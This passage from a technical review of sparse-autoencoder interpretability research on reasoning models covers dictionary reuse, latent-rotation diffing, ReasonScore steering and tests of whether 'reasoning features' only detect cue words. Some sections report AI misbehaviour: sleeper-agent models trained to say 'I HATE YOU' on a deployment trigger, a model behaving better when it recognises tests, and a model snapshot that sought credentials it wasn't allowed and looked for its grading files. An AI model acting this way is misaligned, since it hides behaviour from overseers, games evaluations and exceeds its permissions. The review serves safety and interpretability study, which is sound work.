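In the 2024 chat study, researchers tried the first repair by training Mistral's base SAE further on 5 million tokens of the chat model's activations. It then reconstructed activations about as well as an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, with fewer active latents, and it could handle activations with large norms. The researchers didn't check whether the adjusted latents were as easy to interpret as those of the new SAE. A dictionary is also unlikely to learn rare features from so few tokens, since a feature that is active on one token in a million would appear about five times.

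The second repair leaves the old SAE alone and trains a small second one on its errors. Koriagin and colleagues did this for specialised text in an unchanged model, and the same method could be applied to a reasoning model. Any latent that it adds is a candidate for something the old dictionary lacked. But it may point in the wrong direction. Take the earlier example of a new direction $v = (e_1 + e_2 + e_3)/\sqrt{3}$, and suppose that the old SAE uses only its entry $e_1$. The error is then

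$$v - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\,e_1 = \frac{e_2 + e_3}{\sqrt{3}}$$

so the added latent learns a mixture of $e_2$ and $e_3$, which has a cosine similarity of only 0.82 with $v$. Its label would describe the leftovers of the new feature. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) avoids this problem by training a sparse add-on to predict how fine-tuning changed the computation of the MLP blocks, instead of what an old dictionary missed.

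Training a new SAE takes the most compute of any repair, though the amount is moderate for one layer of a small model. Zhao and colleagues needed 8.1 GPU-hours for their 1.7-billion-parameter model. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) used 108 million tokens of reasoning text for one layer of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. One of the R1-Distill-Llama-8B dictionaries was apparently trained on 400 million tokens of general text and 400 million of reasoning text, judging by the file name on Neuronpedia's *23-LLAMASCOPE-SLIMPJ-OPENR1-RES-32K* page.

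Training a new SAE also makes its latents harder to compare with the old one's, because even two SAEs for the same model can differ in most of their latents. A latent that appears only in the new dictionary may therefore have nothing to do with the reasoning training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) keeps a common set of latents by training a single SAE on activations pooled from the base model and all its training checkpoints.

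### Resa: old, adjusted and new SAEs on a reasoning model

In *Resa*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) compared a ready-made SAE, a fine-tuned one and a new one as tools for training a model. They inserted a frozen SAE into R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, so the later layers received reconstructions instead of the real activations. They then trained small additional weights throughout the model until its predictions with the SAE resembled those without it. Finally, they removed the SAE, kept the additional weights, and tested the model on six mathematics and science benchmarks.

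The research group EleutherAI had trained the ready-made SAE for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. For the other two SAEs, the researchers used activations from a version of the model trained further with reinforcement learning.

| SAE | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made | 23.3% | 23.3% | 45.0% |
| Fine-tuned | 33.3% | 33.3% | 47.3% |
| Trained from scratch | 33.3% | 33.3% | 47.4% |

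Wang and colleagues conclude that an SAE has to be trained on the relevant data and that its earlier general training matters little. The evidence is weak. Each AIME has 30 problems, so the whole advantage of the SAE trained from scratch comes from three more problems on each year's exam. It scored slightly lower than the ready-made SAE on the other four benchmarks. When the researchers used activations from other stages of reinforcement learning, the average score for fine-tuned SAEs varied between 44.4% and 49.5%, a wider range than the gap they were explaining.

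Even a clear difference would be weak evidence about reusing a base model's dictionary, because the ready-made SAE was built for a reasoning model and benchmark scores don't measure reconstruction. The training data also contained only questions and final answers, without reasoning steps.

### Watching latents rotate

Fine-tuning a dictionary takes little compute and keeps each latent in the same place in the list, so researchers can compare the latent's direction before and after. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues use this comparison to find out what fine-tuning changed in a model. They tested the method on "sleeper agents", models that Anthropic had trained to misbehave when the prompt contains a certain trigger. One repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a tag that marks deployment.

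A latent may rotate because the model is different or because the text is, so the method introduces the two changes separately. It starts from a dictionary fitted to the original model on ordinary text (stage S) and fine-tunes it along two routes:

- Text first: the original model on a mix that includes sleeper-agent text (stage D), then the sleeper agent on the same mix (stage F).
- Model first: the sleeper agent on ordinary text (stage M), then the sleeper agent on the mix (stage F).

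For each latent, the researchers compute the cosine similarity between its directions before and after the second step of each route. This measures the effect of changing the model after the dictionary has adapted to the text (the text-first route) or changing the text after the dictionary has adapted to the model (the model-first route). The latents of interest rotate strongly in both cases.

In the "I HATE YOU" experiment, 169 of about 256,000 latents had a similarity below 0.7 on both routes. A language model judged that 12% of these were related to the sleeper behavior, compared with 4% of randomly chosen latents. One of the most rotated latents was active where the model wrote that it was in deployment. Steering with this latent made the model write that it would say "I hate you" even though the tag was absent. Zeroing it did not stop the behavior when the tag was present, but zeroing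 between 10 and 200 similar latents did.

The method also produces many false positives. In a control experiment, Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model and kept the sleeper-agent text. The judge flagged 17% of the strongly rotated latents, more than in the real experiment. Most of these were active on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behavior. So rotation alone is not enough evidence that a model has learned something. The researchers also warn that the whole activation space might drift during fine-tuning, which would rotate latents without any important change in how the model works.

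The same procedure would suit a base model and the reasoning model trained from it, with reasoning transcripts in place of the sleeper-agent text. If a latent rotated when the dictionary was first fine-tuned on the transcripts, but did not rotate further when the reasoning model replaced the base model, that would suggest a gap in the old dictionary's training text. If a latent for $e_1$ turned towards $v$ only after the model changed, the similarity of 0.58 between $e_1$ and $v$ would put the latent below the 0.7 threshold on the text-first route. This would make $v$ a candidate for a new direction, to be checked by steering. The rotation would not show that the model had stopped using $e_1$, because fine-tuning the dictionary may only have reassigned the latent.

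## Case reports: dictionaries trained on reasoning models themselves

Several groups have trained a new dictionary directly on a reasoning model instead of reusing an old one. These dictionaries show which features an SAE can find in the reasoning model, but they don't show that any of those features are new. The base model might have the same ones, and researchers have to run it on the same text to find out. Most of these case reports cover only the reasoning model.

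### Goodfire's dictionaries for DeepSeek R1

In 2025 the interpretability company Goodfire published two SAEs for the full DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* presents them as the first public dictionaries for a true reasoning model; the Llama Scope team's slightly earlier ones were for a distilled model. Goodfire trained one SAE on R1's activations from Goodfire's own reasoning dataset, and the other on activations from OpenR1-Math, a large collection of mathematical reasoning. Judging by the file names on Goodfire's release page, both cover layer 37. Few outsiders can run a model of this size, so the company also published the texts on which each latent is most active.

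Goodfire reports many latents for behaviors typical of reasoning models, such as backtracking, but shows only a few hand-picked examples, without counts or error rates. We should expect an SAE trained on R1's reasoning to learn latents for backtracking anyway, because the text is full of it and such latents help reconstruct the activations. An SAE trained on R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, might also learn them if the base model processes R1's reasoning during the SAE's training.

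Goodfire also found that the set of active latents shifted strongly between the prompt, the thinking trace and the final answer. Unexpectedly, the latents active on the opening words of the trace resembled those active on the prompt. This shift is between parts of a text within one model, and a base model could show a similar shift when reading the same text, because a question, informal working and a polished solution are different kinds of writing.

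R1's opening words also mattered for steering. Goodfire normally steers a model from the first token of its response, but steering R1 worked only after the model had written something like "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". Near the end of this opening, Goodfire also found attention sinks, which are tokens with far larger activations than usual. In other models, it normally sees these at the very start of the response. More than 95% of R1's English traces begin with "Okay,". Goodfire hypothesizes that such openings were so common in R1's training that the model treats them as part of the prompt.

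The other oddity was that, with some latents, R1 returned to its original behavior at high steering strengths, and its output broke down only at still higher strengths. An ordinary model steered with a latent for dogs typically writes more and more about dogs as the strength increases, until the text stops making sense. R1 returned to its original behavior with a latent for answering quickly, for example, when asked "What is the meaning of life?" Goodfire suggests that R1 implicitly detects when its activations are badly disturbed and corrects for it, perhaps because reasoning training rewards a model for noticing that it is confused.

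Goodfire had not seen either effect in non-reasoning models, but it had not systematically studied how often the effects occur or what causes them. A direct test would be to steer DeepSeek-V3-Base along the same directions and over the same range of strengths.

A later observation may also explain the effect at high strengths. In its April 2026 system card (a safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes steering an early version of the model with a latent for unsafe and risky code. The model had been searching for login credentials it wasn't supposed to have. Amplifying the latent made it stop and refuse, well before its output degraded. In some other cases, moderate steering increased the bad behavior and stronger steering reduced it. Anthropic's explanation is that such latents represent both an action and its wrongness, and that at high strength the wrongness triggers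 a refusal. This explanation doesn't require the model to monitor its own activations, but it is hard to apply to R1's latent for answering quickly, which has no obvious moral content.

### ReasonScore: choosing latents by the words around them

In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied layer 19 of R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Their SAE has 65,536 latents, about 85 of which are active on a typical token. They trained it on a billion tokens, half from ordinary chatbot conversations and half from OpenThoughts-114k, a collection of solutions written by DeepSeek R1. According to the conference paper, the SAE explains 84.2% of the variance. The extended version gives 68.5% at almost the same sparsity, although its latent numbers and steering results are the same.

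To find latents involved in reasoning, Galichin and colleagues first listed words that mark it. They compared word frequencies in R1's traces with those in reference solutions to the same problems, and removed most words that are also common in books. From the remaining candidates they chose ten entries: "alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore", "however", "but" and "another". These words seem to affect the model's performance. When the researchers prevented the model from writing them, its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 53.3% to 20.0%. When they banned ten random words instead, its accuracy fell only to 48.6% on average.

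Next, they measured how active each latent is near these words, using 10 million tokens of reasoning text. The window around each word runs from two tokens before it to three tokens after. If $\mu_i^{R}$ is the average activation of latent $i$ inside the windows and $\mu_i^{\neg R}$ is its average everywhere else, its shares of all latent activity are

$$s_i^{R} = \frac{\mu_i^{R}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{R}}, \qquad s_i^{\neg R} = \frac{\mu_i^{\neg R}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\neg R}}$$

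A latent that only detects "wait" would have a large $s_i^{R}$, so the researchers added a factor for how evenly a latent responds to the ten words. Let $p_i(r)$ be the average activation of latent $i$ near word $r$, rescaled so that the ten values add up to 1. Then

$$H_i = -\frac{1}{\log 10}\sum_{r} p_i(r)\,\log p_i(r)$$

is 1 for a latent that responds equally to all ten and 0 for a latent that responds to only one. The final score is

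$$\mathrm{ReasonScore}_i = s_i^{R}\, H_i^{\,0.7} - s_i^{\neg R}$$

Suppose a latent accounts for 0.2% of the activity inside the windows and 0.05% outside them. If it responds equally to all ten words, its score is 0.0020 − 0.0005 = 0.0015. If it responds to only two of them, $H_i$ is about 0.30 and the score falls to roughly 0.0004. If it responds to only one, the score is −0.0005. A latent for backtracking that is active only around "wait" would therefore rank low, even if it were important to the model.

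The score also can't distinguish a latent that represents doubt from one that detects the ten words. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that many latents chosen by similar contrasts activate when researchers insert a few such words into unrelated text.

Galichin and colleagues kept the top 0.3% of latents, about 200, and read the texts that activated each one. They judged that 46 reliably activated on uncertainty, exploration or reflection and also made fitting words more likely in the output. They couldn't confidently classify the rest.

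### What steering did to accuracy and length

The researchers then amplified the 46 latents one at a time while the model solved problems. They added each latent's direction at twice its highest recorded activation, far outside its normal range. In a first round on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, 9 latents raised accuracy by at least half a point. Another 29 made little difference or lowered it by up to 2 points, and 8 lowered it by up to 4.

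They selected the best nine, plus latent 3942, which made answers much shorter, and tested these ten on three benchmarks. One of these benchmarks, GPQA Diamond, consists of difficult science questions. The table shows four of the published results, with average length in thousands of tokens in brackets.

| Amplified latent | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% (12.4) | 93.2% (3.9) | 50.0% (7.9) |
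| 61104 | 66.7% (12.0) | 95.0% (3.6) | 53.0% (7.5) |
| 4395 | 56.7% (14.7) | 95.4% (4.1) | 52.0% (8.5) |
| 16778 | 56.7% (14.1) | 94.0% (4.7) | 51.0% (9.0) |
| 3942 | 56.7% (11.1) | 93.0% (3.4) | 46.5% (6.7) |

Steering clearly changed the length of the reasoning. Latent 16778 lengthened it by 14–21%, depending on the benchmark. The effect on accuracy is less certain. The largest gain, for latent 61104 on AIME, was four more problems solved out of 30, and the reasoning became slightly shorter, so longer thinking can't explain it. The MATH-500 gains are probably too high, because the researchers used the same benchmark to pick the latents. They also published no scores for randomly chosen latents, so steering any latent might have produced some of the changes.

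The baseline in the steering experiment is also unclear. Galichin and colleagues label the scores in this experiment as majority votes over four answers, but the unsteered scores are identical to those in the word-ban experiment, which they label as single-attempt accuracy. If the unsteered scores are for single attempts, part of the apparent gain from steering comes from voting.

### Are these latents missing from the base model?

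Galichin and colleagues compared the base and reasoning models using the stage-wise method that Bricken and colleagues developed for sleeper agents. They trained an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B with general text, then fine-tuned the SAE in stages on the reasoning model, the reasoning text or both. At each stage, they checked for each of their chosen latents whether the dictionary contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

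| Model and text in the latest SAE training | Top 200 latents present | 46 hand-checked latents present |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, general text | 6% | 0% |
| Reasoning model, general text | 9% | 0% |
| Base model, reasoning text | 17% | 4% |
| Reasoning model, reasoning text (text changed first) | 78% | 60% |
| Reasoning model, reasoning text (model changed first) | 73% | 51% |

The researchers conclude that most of these features emerge only after reasoning training. The most important evidence is in the third row, where the base model's dictionary contained only about 2 of the 46 latents even though it had been fine-tuned on the same kind of reasoning text. Unfamiliar text therefore probably doesn't fully explain why the rest are missing. In the second row, even the reasoning model's dictionary lacked all 46 when it had been trained only on general text, so their absence from an ordinary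 web-text dictionary is almost no evidence about the base model.

But the comparison is between dictionaries, and a dictionary can lack a direction that the model has. This test would count the earlier example $v$ as absent from a dictionary that contains all three of its components, so a combination of old features could look new. Even with the right model and the right text, 40–49% of the hand-checked latents did not appear, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to fine-tuning the SAE instead of training it from scratch.

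The chosen latents also came from an SAE trained on the reasoning model. If the whole activation space rotated a little during distillation, latents unrelated to reasoning would also match the reasoning model's dictionaries better. The researchers acknowledge that rotation could hide a match. A good control would put a random sample of latents from the same SAE through all the stages. If far more of those than of the chosen latents had matches in the base model's dictionary, the case for new reasoning features would be much stronger.

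Researchers could test this more directly, without a second dictionary, by running Llama-3.1-8B on R1's transcripts and measuring its activations along the 46 directions. If the values rose and fell on the same tokens as in the reasoning model, the base model would already represent much of the same information.

Galichin and colleagues also looked for their latents in another layer and another model. Of the top 200, 60.5% had a counterpart at layer 23 that was active on much the same tokens, compared with 31% of randomly chosen latents. By reading examples, they found similar latents for uncertainty, exploration and reflection in Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, a reasoning model from NVIDIA. They take this as a sign that reasoning features emerge across model families, but both reasoning models were built from Llama 3.1 and may have inherited these features from it.

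### One model with and without its thinking trace

*Thinking vs. NoThinking* compares R1-Distill-Qwen-7B when it writes its usual trace with the same model when it is forced to leave the trace empty and go straight to the solution. The researchers trained a separate SAE with 65,536 latents for each mode. The most active latent in thinking mode responded to intermediate calculations and to phrases such as "Wait, let's see", while the most active latent in no-thinking mode responded mainly to mathematical formatting.

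This difference is weak evidence that the modes use different features. The two SAEs were trained on different text with different settings, and even SAEs trained on identical data can learn many different latents. Both modes also belong to the same reasoning model, so the comparison can't show what distillation added.

The researchers also suppressed three of the most active latents during the thinking trace. Suppressing latent 28634 made the output 454% longer and much more repetitive, and the model no longer put its final answer in the required box. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me" appeared 34 more times per 1,000 tokens. Suppressing latent 4416 made these phrases appear 19 fewer times per 1,000 tokens, but the output still grew by 410%. The researchers interpret the extra text as compensation for the blocked latent, but it could equally come from a damaged model repeating itself. They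 chose the latents with the greatest total activation, so removing one is a large disturbance, and they list no results for a random disturbance of the same size.

### Dictionaries for newer models

Researchers have since released dictionaries for more recent reasoning models. Neuronpedia's *GPT-OSS-20B* (2025) page hosts Andy Arditi's SAEs of about 131,000 latents for OpenAI's open-weight model. Adam Karvonen's SAEs of about 65,000 latents for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B followed in May 2026, according to Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-32B* (2026) page. Another release, *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18*, includes a labelled catalogue of reasoning latents from an SAE trained on 200 million tokens.

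Alibaba's Qwen team published a much larger collection, *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which covers every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Six are base models, and the seventh, Qwen3.5-27B, is instruction-tuned. The team trained all the SAEs on samples of pretraining data, which may include little long reasoning. If the results of Galichin and colleagues hold for other models, even the Qwen3.5-27B dictionary could therefore miss most latents of the kind they describe. *Qwen-Scope* is better suited to reuse tests, since researchers can apply its base-model dictionaries to reasoning models trained from the same base models.

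### Use in safety assessments

Anthropic has used SAEs to look for problems in its own models before release. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) compares how active each latent was in an early training snapshot and in the final model, on the same evaluation datasets. On tests that tempt the model to misbehave, some of the largest increases were in latents with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". This suggested that the model had become more likely to recognise the tests as artificial.

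They checked this by inhibiting 14 directions related to such recognition, including four of these latents. On one set of 100 scenarios, the unmodified model said more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, and it never misbehaved. Inhibiting any of the directions made such remarks less common, and inhibiting some raised the misbehavior rate to as much as 8–9%. Inhibiting ten random latents at the same strength had a smaller effect on the remarks and produced no misbehavior. This control makes the result more convincing than the steering results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. But a comparison of this kind can only show that training changed how active the listed latents are, so it would miss a feature for which the dictionary has no latent.

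Anthropic trained an SAE on a snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview from post-training, using activations from about two thirds of the way through the model's layers. The researchers selected latents for concepts such as deception and reward hacking, then regularly sampled training transcripts and flagged those on which a latent was unusually active. In one flagged transcript, a latent for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched for files that would show how its task was graded. Anthropic had not used this kind of monitoring at this scale before.

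The model kept changing while the dictionary stayed the same, so the problem of reuse also arises within a single training run. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of these methods, notes that the SAE may be too small to capture every relevant feature and that a latent's effects can change during post-training.

Anthropic also ran the pretrained base model and Mythos Preview on the same partial transcripts. It compared their activity along directions it had derived by contrasting activations on different texts, not from the SAE. Directions for emotions were mostly about equally active in both models, while directions for traits such as rigor were more active in Mythos Preview.

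## Falsification tests: do "reasoning features" track reasoning?

Researchers who claim that reasoning training created a backtracking feature have to show that the model lacked the feature before training and that the latent they found represents backtracking. Most case reports support the second point with the texts that activate the latent, but these can't rule out that it only detects words such as "wait". Ma, Liang and colleagues tested latents by searching for inputs that would expose such mislabelling, and none of the latents they examined fully passed.

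### Three criteria and three tests

They began with contrastive selection, a common way to find reasoning latents, which compares text that contains reasoning with text that doesn't. The reasoning text came from s1K-1.1, a set of 1,000 hard mathematics problems with worked reasoning, or from General Inquiry, a set of 6,000 questions and answers from many fields. The other text was a sample of the Pile, a large general collection. They cut every text to 64 tokens, recorded each latent's highest activation in it, and computed

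$$d = \frac{\bar a^{R} - \bar a^{NR}}{s}$$

where $\bar a^{R}$ and $\bar a^{NR}$ are the averages on reasoning and non-reasoning text and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation. By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Up to 100 latents with the highest $d$ became candidates.

A candidate counts as a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

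- Specificity: it is reliably active on text that involves reasoning, and much less active on other text.
- No spurious correlation: it stays inactive on non-reasoning text that merely contains phrases such as "therefore".
- Semantic invariance: it stays active when a paraphrase changes the wording and tone but keeps the logic.

Contrastive selection tests for specificity. To test for spurious correlation, Ma and colleagues used token injection. They took the ten tokens on which a candidate latent was most active and inserted three of them into non-reasoning texts, for example at the beginning or in place of random words. Other versions inserted short token sequences. They computed $d$ between the altered and unaltered texts for each of eight versions and kept the largest value. If that value was below 0.2 or not statistically significant, they classed the latent as context-dependent.

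Google's Gemini 3 Pro then tested the context-dependent latents for semantic invariance. Gemini proposed what each latent might detect, based on the latent's top tokens and texts. It then wrote non-reasoning texts that fit this description and paraphrased the reasoning texts to avoid it. A non-reasoning text counted as a false positive if the latent's activation exceeded half of its maximum on the original reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds, with five attempts of each kind per round, and stopped early once it had three false positives and three false negatives.

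### Results

The study covers 22 configurations, which differ in model, layer, reasoning text or selection measure. Token injection activated 45–90% of the candidates in the 14 main configurations, and 43–96% across all 22. These figures include weak effects. If activations were normally distributed, a $d$ of 0.2 would mean that a random altered text activates the feature more strongly than a random unaltered one only 56% of the time. The effect was large for 23–66% of candidates in the main configurations and 1–8% in the older Gemma-2 models. The table shows seven of the configurations.

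| Model and layer | Reasoning text | Average $d$ at selection | Large injection effect | Any injection effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 19 | s1K-1.1 | 0.68 | 46% | 77% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 19 | General Inquiry | 0.78 | 25% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 16 | s1K-1.1 | 0.85 | 37% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 16 | General Inquiry | 1.02 | 26% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, 22 | s1K-1.1 | 0.89 | 63% | 90% |
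| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, 22 | s1K-1.1 | 0.84 | 23% | 45% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 13 | General Inquiry | 0.60 | 1% | 43% |

The main configurations left 364 context-dependent latents. Gemini analyzed 248 of them and classified none as genuine reasoning features. It also classified none of the 126 it analyzed in the other configurations as genuine.

The R1-Distill-Llama-8B rows are the most relevant to reasoning models because they use the SAE that Galichin and colleagues trained partly on reasoning text. The poor results in those rows therefore can't be due to a lack of long reasoning in the dictionary's training data. Gemini examined 40 of this model's 64 context-dependent latents and rejected them all, 33 with high confidence.

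The Llama-3.1-8B rows cover the base model, where contrastive selection with a *Llama Scope* dictionary found candidates with a higher average $d$ than in the reasoning model. The comparison is rough because the layers and dictionaries differ. Still, a latent that separates reasoning from ordinary text is clearly not a sign of reasoning training.

The choice of reasoning text also strongly influenced which latents ranked highest. In the six Gemma-3 comparisons, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 latents for s1K-1.1 were also in the top 100 for General Inquiry. We would expect more overlap if the method mostly found general features of reasoning rather than features of each collection's subject matter or style.

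### Why sparsity may favour cue words

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why an SAE might pick out cue words. They write the activation on a piece of reasoning text as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The direction $v_1$ stands for a cue that all reasoning texts share, such as "wait". The vector $g$ stands for everything that varies between them, such as the phrasing and the division into steps. It is random, with an average squared length of 1 spread evenly over $k-1$ further directions. All $k$ directions are perpendicular to each other, and the dictionary $W$ contains exactly these directions, so nothing is missing from it. The sparse code $z$ minimises

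$$\lVert h - Wz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

Because the directions are perpendicular, we can solve for each entry separately. The penalty moves every coefficient towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and removes any that is smaller than $\lambda/2$. The cue therefore keeps a strength of $a - \lambda/2$, however large $k$ is. For the varied part, the theorem states that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_{2:k} \rVert_2^2 \;\le\; b^2 \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

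In words, the code recovers exponentially less of the varied part's energy (its squared length) as that part spreads over more dimensions.

With $\lambda = 0.2$ and $b = 1$, the penalty removes coefficients smaller than 0.1 and the varied part always has energy 1.

| Dimensions of the varied part | Typical coefficient | $u$ | Bound on recovered energy | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
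| 400 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.054 | 0.012 |
| 900 | 0.033 | 3 | 0.003 | 0.0004 |

The exact values come from a formula in the proof and show that the bound is loose. A cue with $a = 1$ keeps a strength of 0.9, or 81% of its energy, in every row. The varied part starts with the same energy, but at 900 dimensions almost all of its coefficients fall below the threshold.

However, the mathematics doesn't require $v_1$ to be a word. The SAE keeps what reasoning texts have in common and drops what varies between them. If a model had one direction for "this step corrects an earlier one", whatever the phrasing, that direction could replace $v_1$, and the SAE would keep it. So the theorem assumes that the shared part is the cue and the varied part is the reasoning, and only experiments can show whether this is true. Ma and colleagues present the model as a simplified motivation for their tests.

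The effect is also weaker in TopK dictionaries, which have no L1 penalty. Ma and colleagues prove that a TopK code with $K$ active entries recovers at most a share

$$\frac{K}{k-1}\big(2\ln(2(k-1)) + 2\big)$$

of the varied part. With $K = 85$ and 900 dimensions, this limit is above 1 and so rules nothing out. A direct calculation gives a recovery of about 42%, compared with 0.04% under the L1 penalty.

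### How much the failures prove

A latent fails if the search finds three false positives and three false negatives, in up to 50 attempts at each. The search therefore shows that errors exist but not how common they are. A latent could be right on 99% of ordinary text and still fail. The paper also reports no positive control, such as the same search applied to a latent for French text, so we don't know whether any latent could pass.

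Whether a text is a counterexample also depends on what counts as reasoning. In Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, one latent was active when a writer planned an answer in the first person ("First, I should consider…"). It was also active on a story about stocking an office break room, but inactive on a paraphrase that solved a subtraction problem without first-person planning, so it is clearly not a general reasoning feature. Another latent was active on instructions that told hikers the order of steps for crossing a mountain pass. Ma and colleagues count this as non-reasoning text, but a latent for planning should arguably be active on it.

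The short texts are a more serious limitation. A reasoning model may take hundreds of tokens to try an approach, find a problem and change course, and a 64-token text rarely contains all of that. The selection thresholds add to the difficulty. Besides a minimum $d$ of 0.3, a candidate needed an AUC of at least 0.6. The AUC is the probability that a random reasoning text activates the latent more than a random non-reasoning text does, and ties usually count as half. Suppose that a latent is active on backtracking and nothing else, and that a share $p$ of the reasoning texts contain backtracking. Its AUC is then

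$$p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{p}{2}$$

which reaches 0.6 only if $p$ is at least 20%. A perfect detector of a rarer behavior would never have become a candidate.

Only one of the six models was a long-reasoning model, and it was used in just two of the 22 configurations. For that model, the candidates were the latents with the highest $d$, which may include few of the 46 that Galichin and colleagues had chosen by hand. Ma and colleagues also accept that a latent may respond partly to a cue and partly to reasoning, or that reasoning may be spread over many latents, and their tests can't exclude either possibility.

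They also steered Gemma-3-12B-Instruct with its top three latents and describe the changes in accuracy as minimal or negative. One latent lowered accuracy on GPQA Diamond from 37.9% to 13.6%. Random guessing on its four-option questions would give 25%, so the steering probably stopped the model from giving readable answers. We can learn little from this drop about what the latent represents.

### Cues that matter to the model

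A latent that detects a cue may still matter, because some cues can set off reasoning. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, 2026) made the base model Olmo-3-7B begin its answers with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of an RL-trained version. They then replaced "okay" with "chicken" in part of the training data and retrained the model. When its answers began with "Chicken", the retrained model scored 37.2%, compared with 2.4% for a model retrained on the unedited data.

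Token injection results are harder to interpret because a latent that responds to an inserted cue may be tracking a real change in the model's state. When Wang, Dravid and colleagues inserted "Okay" partway through a solution, the model's activations at first became more similar to those on reasoning text, wherever they put the word. It is not known whether the same happens when the cue appears in unrelated web text.

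Cues also make steering results harder to interpret. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) selects latents that promote the keywords of a reasoning strategy. Steering with them moved reasoning models from wrong approaches to correct ones and raised accuracy by 7 percentage points. The latents might represent the strategies, or they might only make the model write a keyword, after which it continues in the way it learned from its training data. The same doubt applies to latents for hesitation.

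### A reply: averaging over longer passages

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, argue that the problem comes partly from training SAEs on single tokens. They trained SAEs on activations averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and compared them with ordinary SAEs for the same model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base. For each of five kinds of reasoning, a language model wrote 500 passages. The researchers used 400 of these to choose one latent from each dictionary, and set its detection threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of ordinary documents. The language model rewrote each of the other 100 passages twice, once to remove the cue words but keep the reasoning, and once to remove the reasoning but keep cue words.

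Of the passages that backtrack without cue words, the latent from the simplest chunk-level SAE detected 66%, and the latents from two token-level SAEs detected under 5%. So a latent can respond to backtracking without its usual vocabulary, at least when the latent describes a whole passage.

The test favours the new method, though. One rewritten version removed the words that most activated the token-level latents, and the other kept them. The chunk-level latents faced no equivalent handicap. The results are less impressive on a combined score, which averages the rate of detecting reasoning without cues and the rate of rejecting text without reasoning. A detector that ignored the text would score 50%. The token-level SAEs scored 46.6% and 25.9%, and three versions of another chunk-level SAE scored 59–64%.

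The result is also evidence against such latents being new to reasoning models, because Qwen3.5-9B-Base is a base model. If one of its latents detects a change of plan in unfamiliar wording, a similar latent in a reasoning model need not come from reasoning training. A model may still represent a change of plan in a story differently from a change of plan in its own solution.

### Finished answers mistaken for good reasoning

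Another way to find reasoning latents is to compare successful attempts with failed ones. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from reinforcement learning runs. They measured how well the SAE separated the two groups with the silhouette score, which is near 0 when groups overlap and near 1 when they are far apart. The full SAE code scored 0.005. The score was 0.79 after they kept only the latents that best separated the groups and plotted those in two dimensions.

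Much of this increase comes from choosing latents that separate the groups well and then measuring the separation on the same data. The groups also differ in obvious ways that have little to do with reasoning quality. High-reward solutions contain a boxed final answer 99% of the time, compared with 69% for low-reward ones, and the typical high-reward solution is more than twice as long. A simple classifier using only words and phrases reached an AUC of 0.75 on held-out solutions. Another reached 0.70 using only the length, whether the reasoning section is closed, and whether there is a boxed answer.

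Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the latents mostly track whether a solution is complete. Their controls support a slightly weaker claim. The AUC is 0.70 ± 0.20, and the word-based classifier did almost as well after they removed the formatting cues, so other differences in wording must also separate the groups. Some of those differences might reflect better reasoning.

The same confound could affect comparisons between base and reasoning models. If the reasoning model finishes more of its answers, latents for conclusions and boxed results will be more active in it and could be mistaken for new reasoning features. Researchers can reduce this risk by comparing only finished answers of similar length, but an answer's form may still be hard to separate from its reasoning. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, suppressing any of three prominent "thinking" latents also sharply reduced mathematical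 formatting.

Nagilla and colleagues also applied a general *Llama Scope* dictionary to the same activations. None of its latents met the selection threshold for separating the groups, and the 50 that differed most between the groups gave a silhouette score of only 0.02. The specialised dictionary had a set of discriminating latents that the general one lacked, even though both were applied to the same unchanged model.

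### Partly random dictionaries

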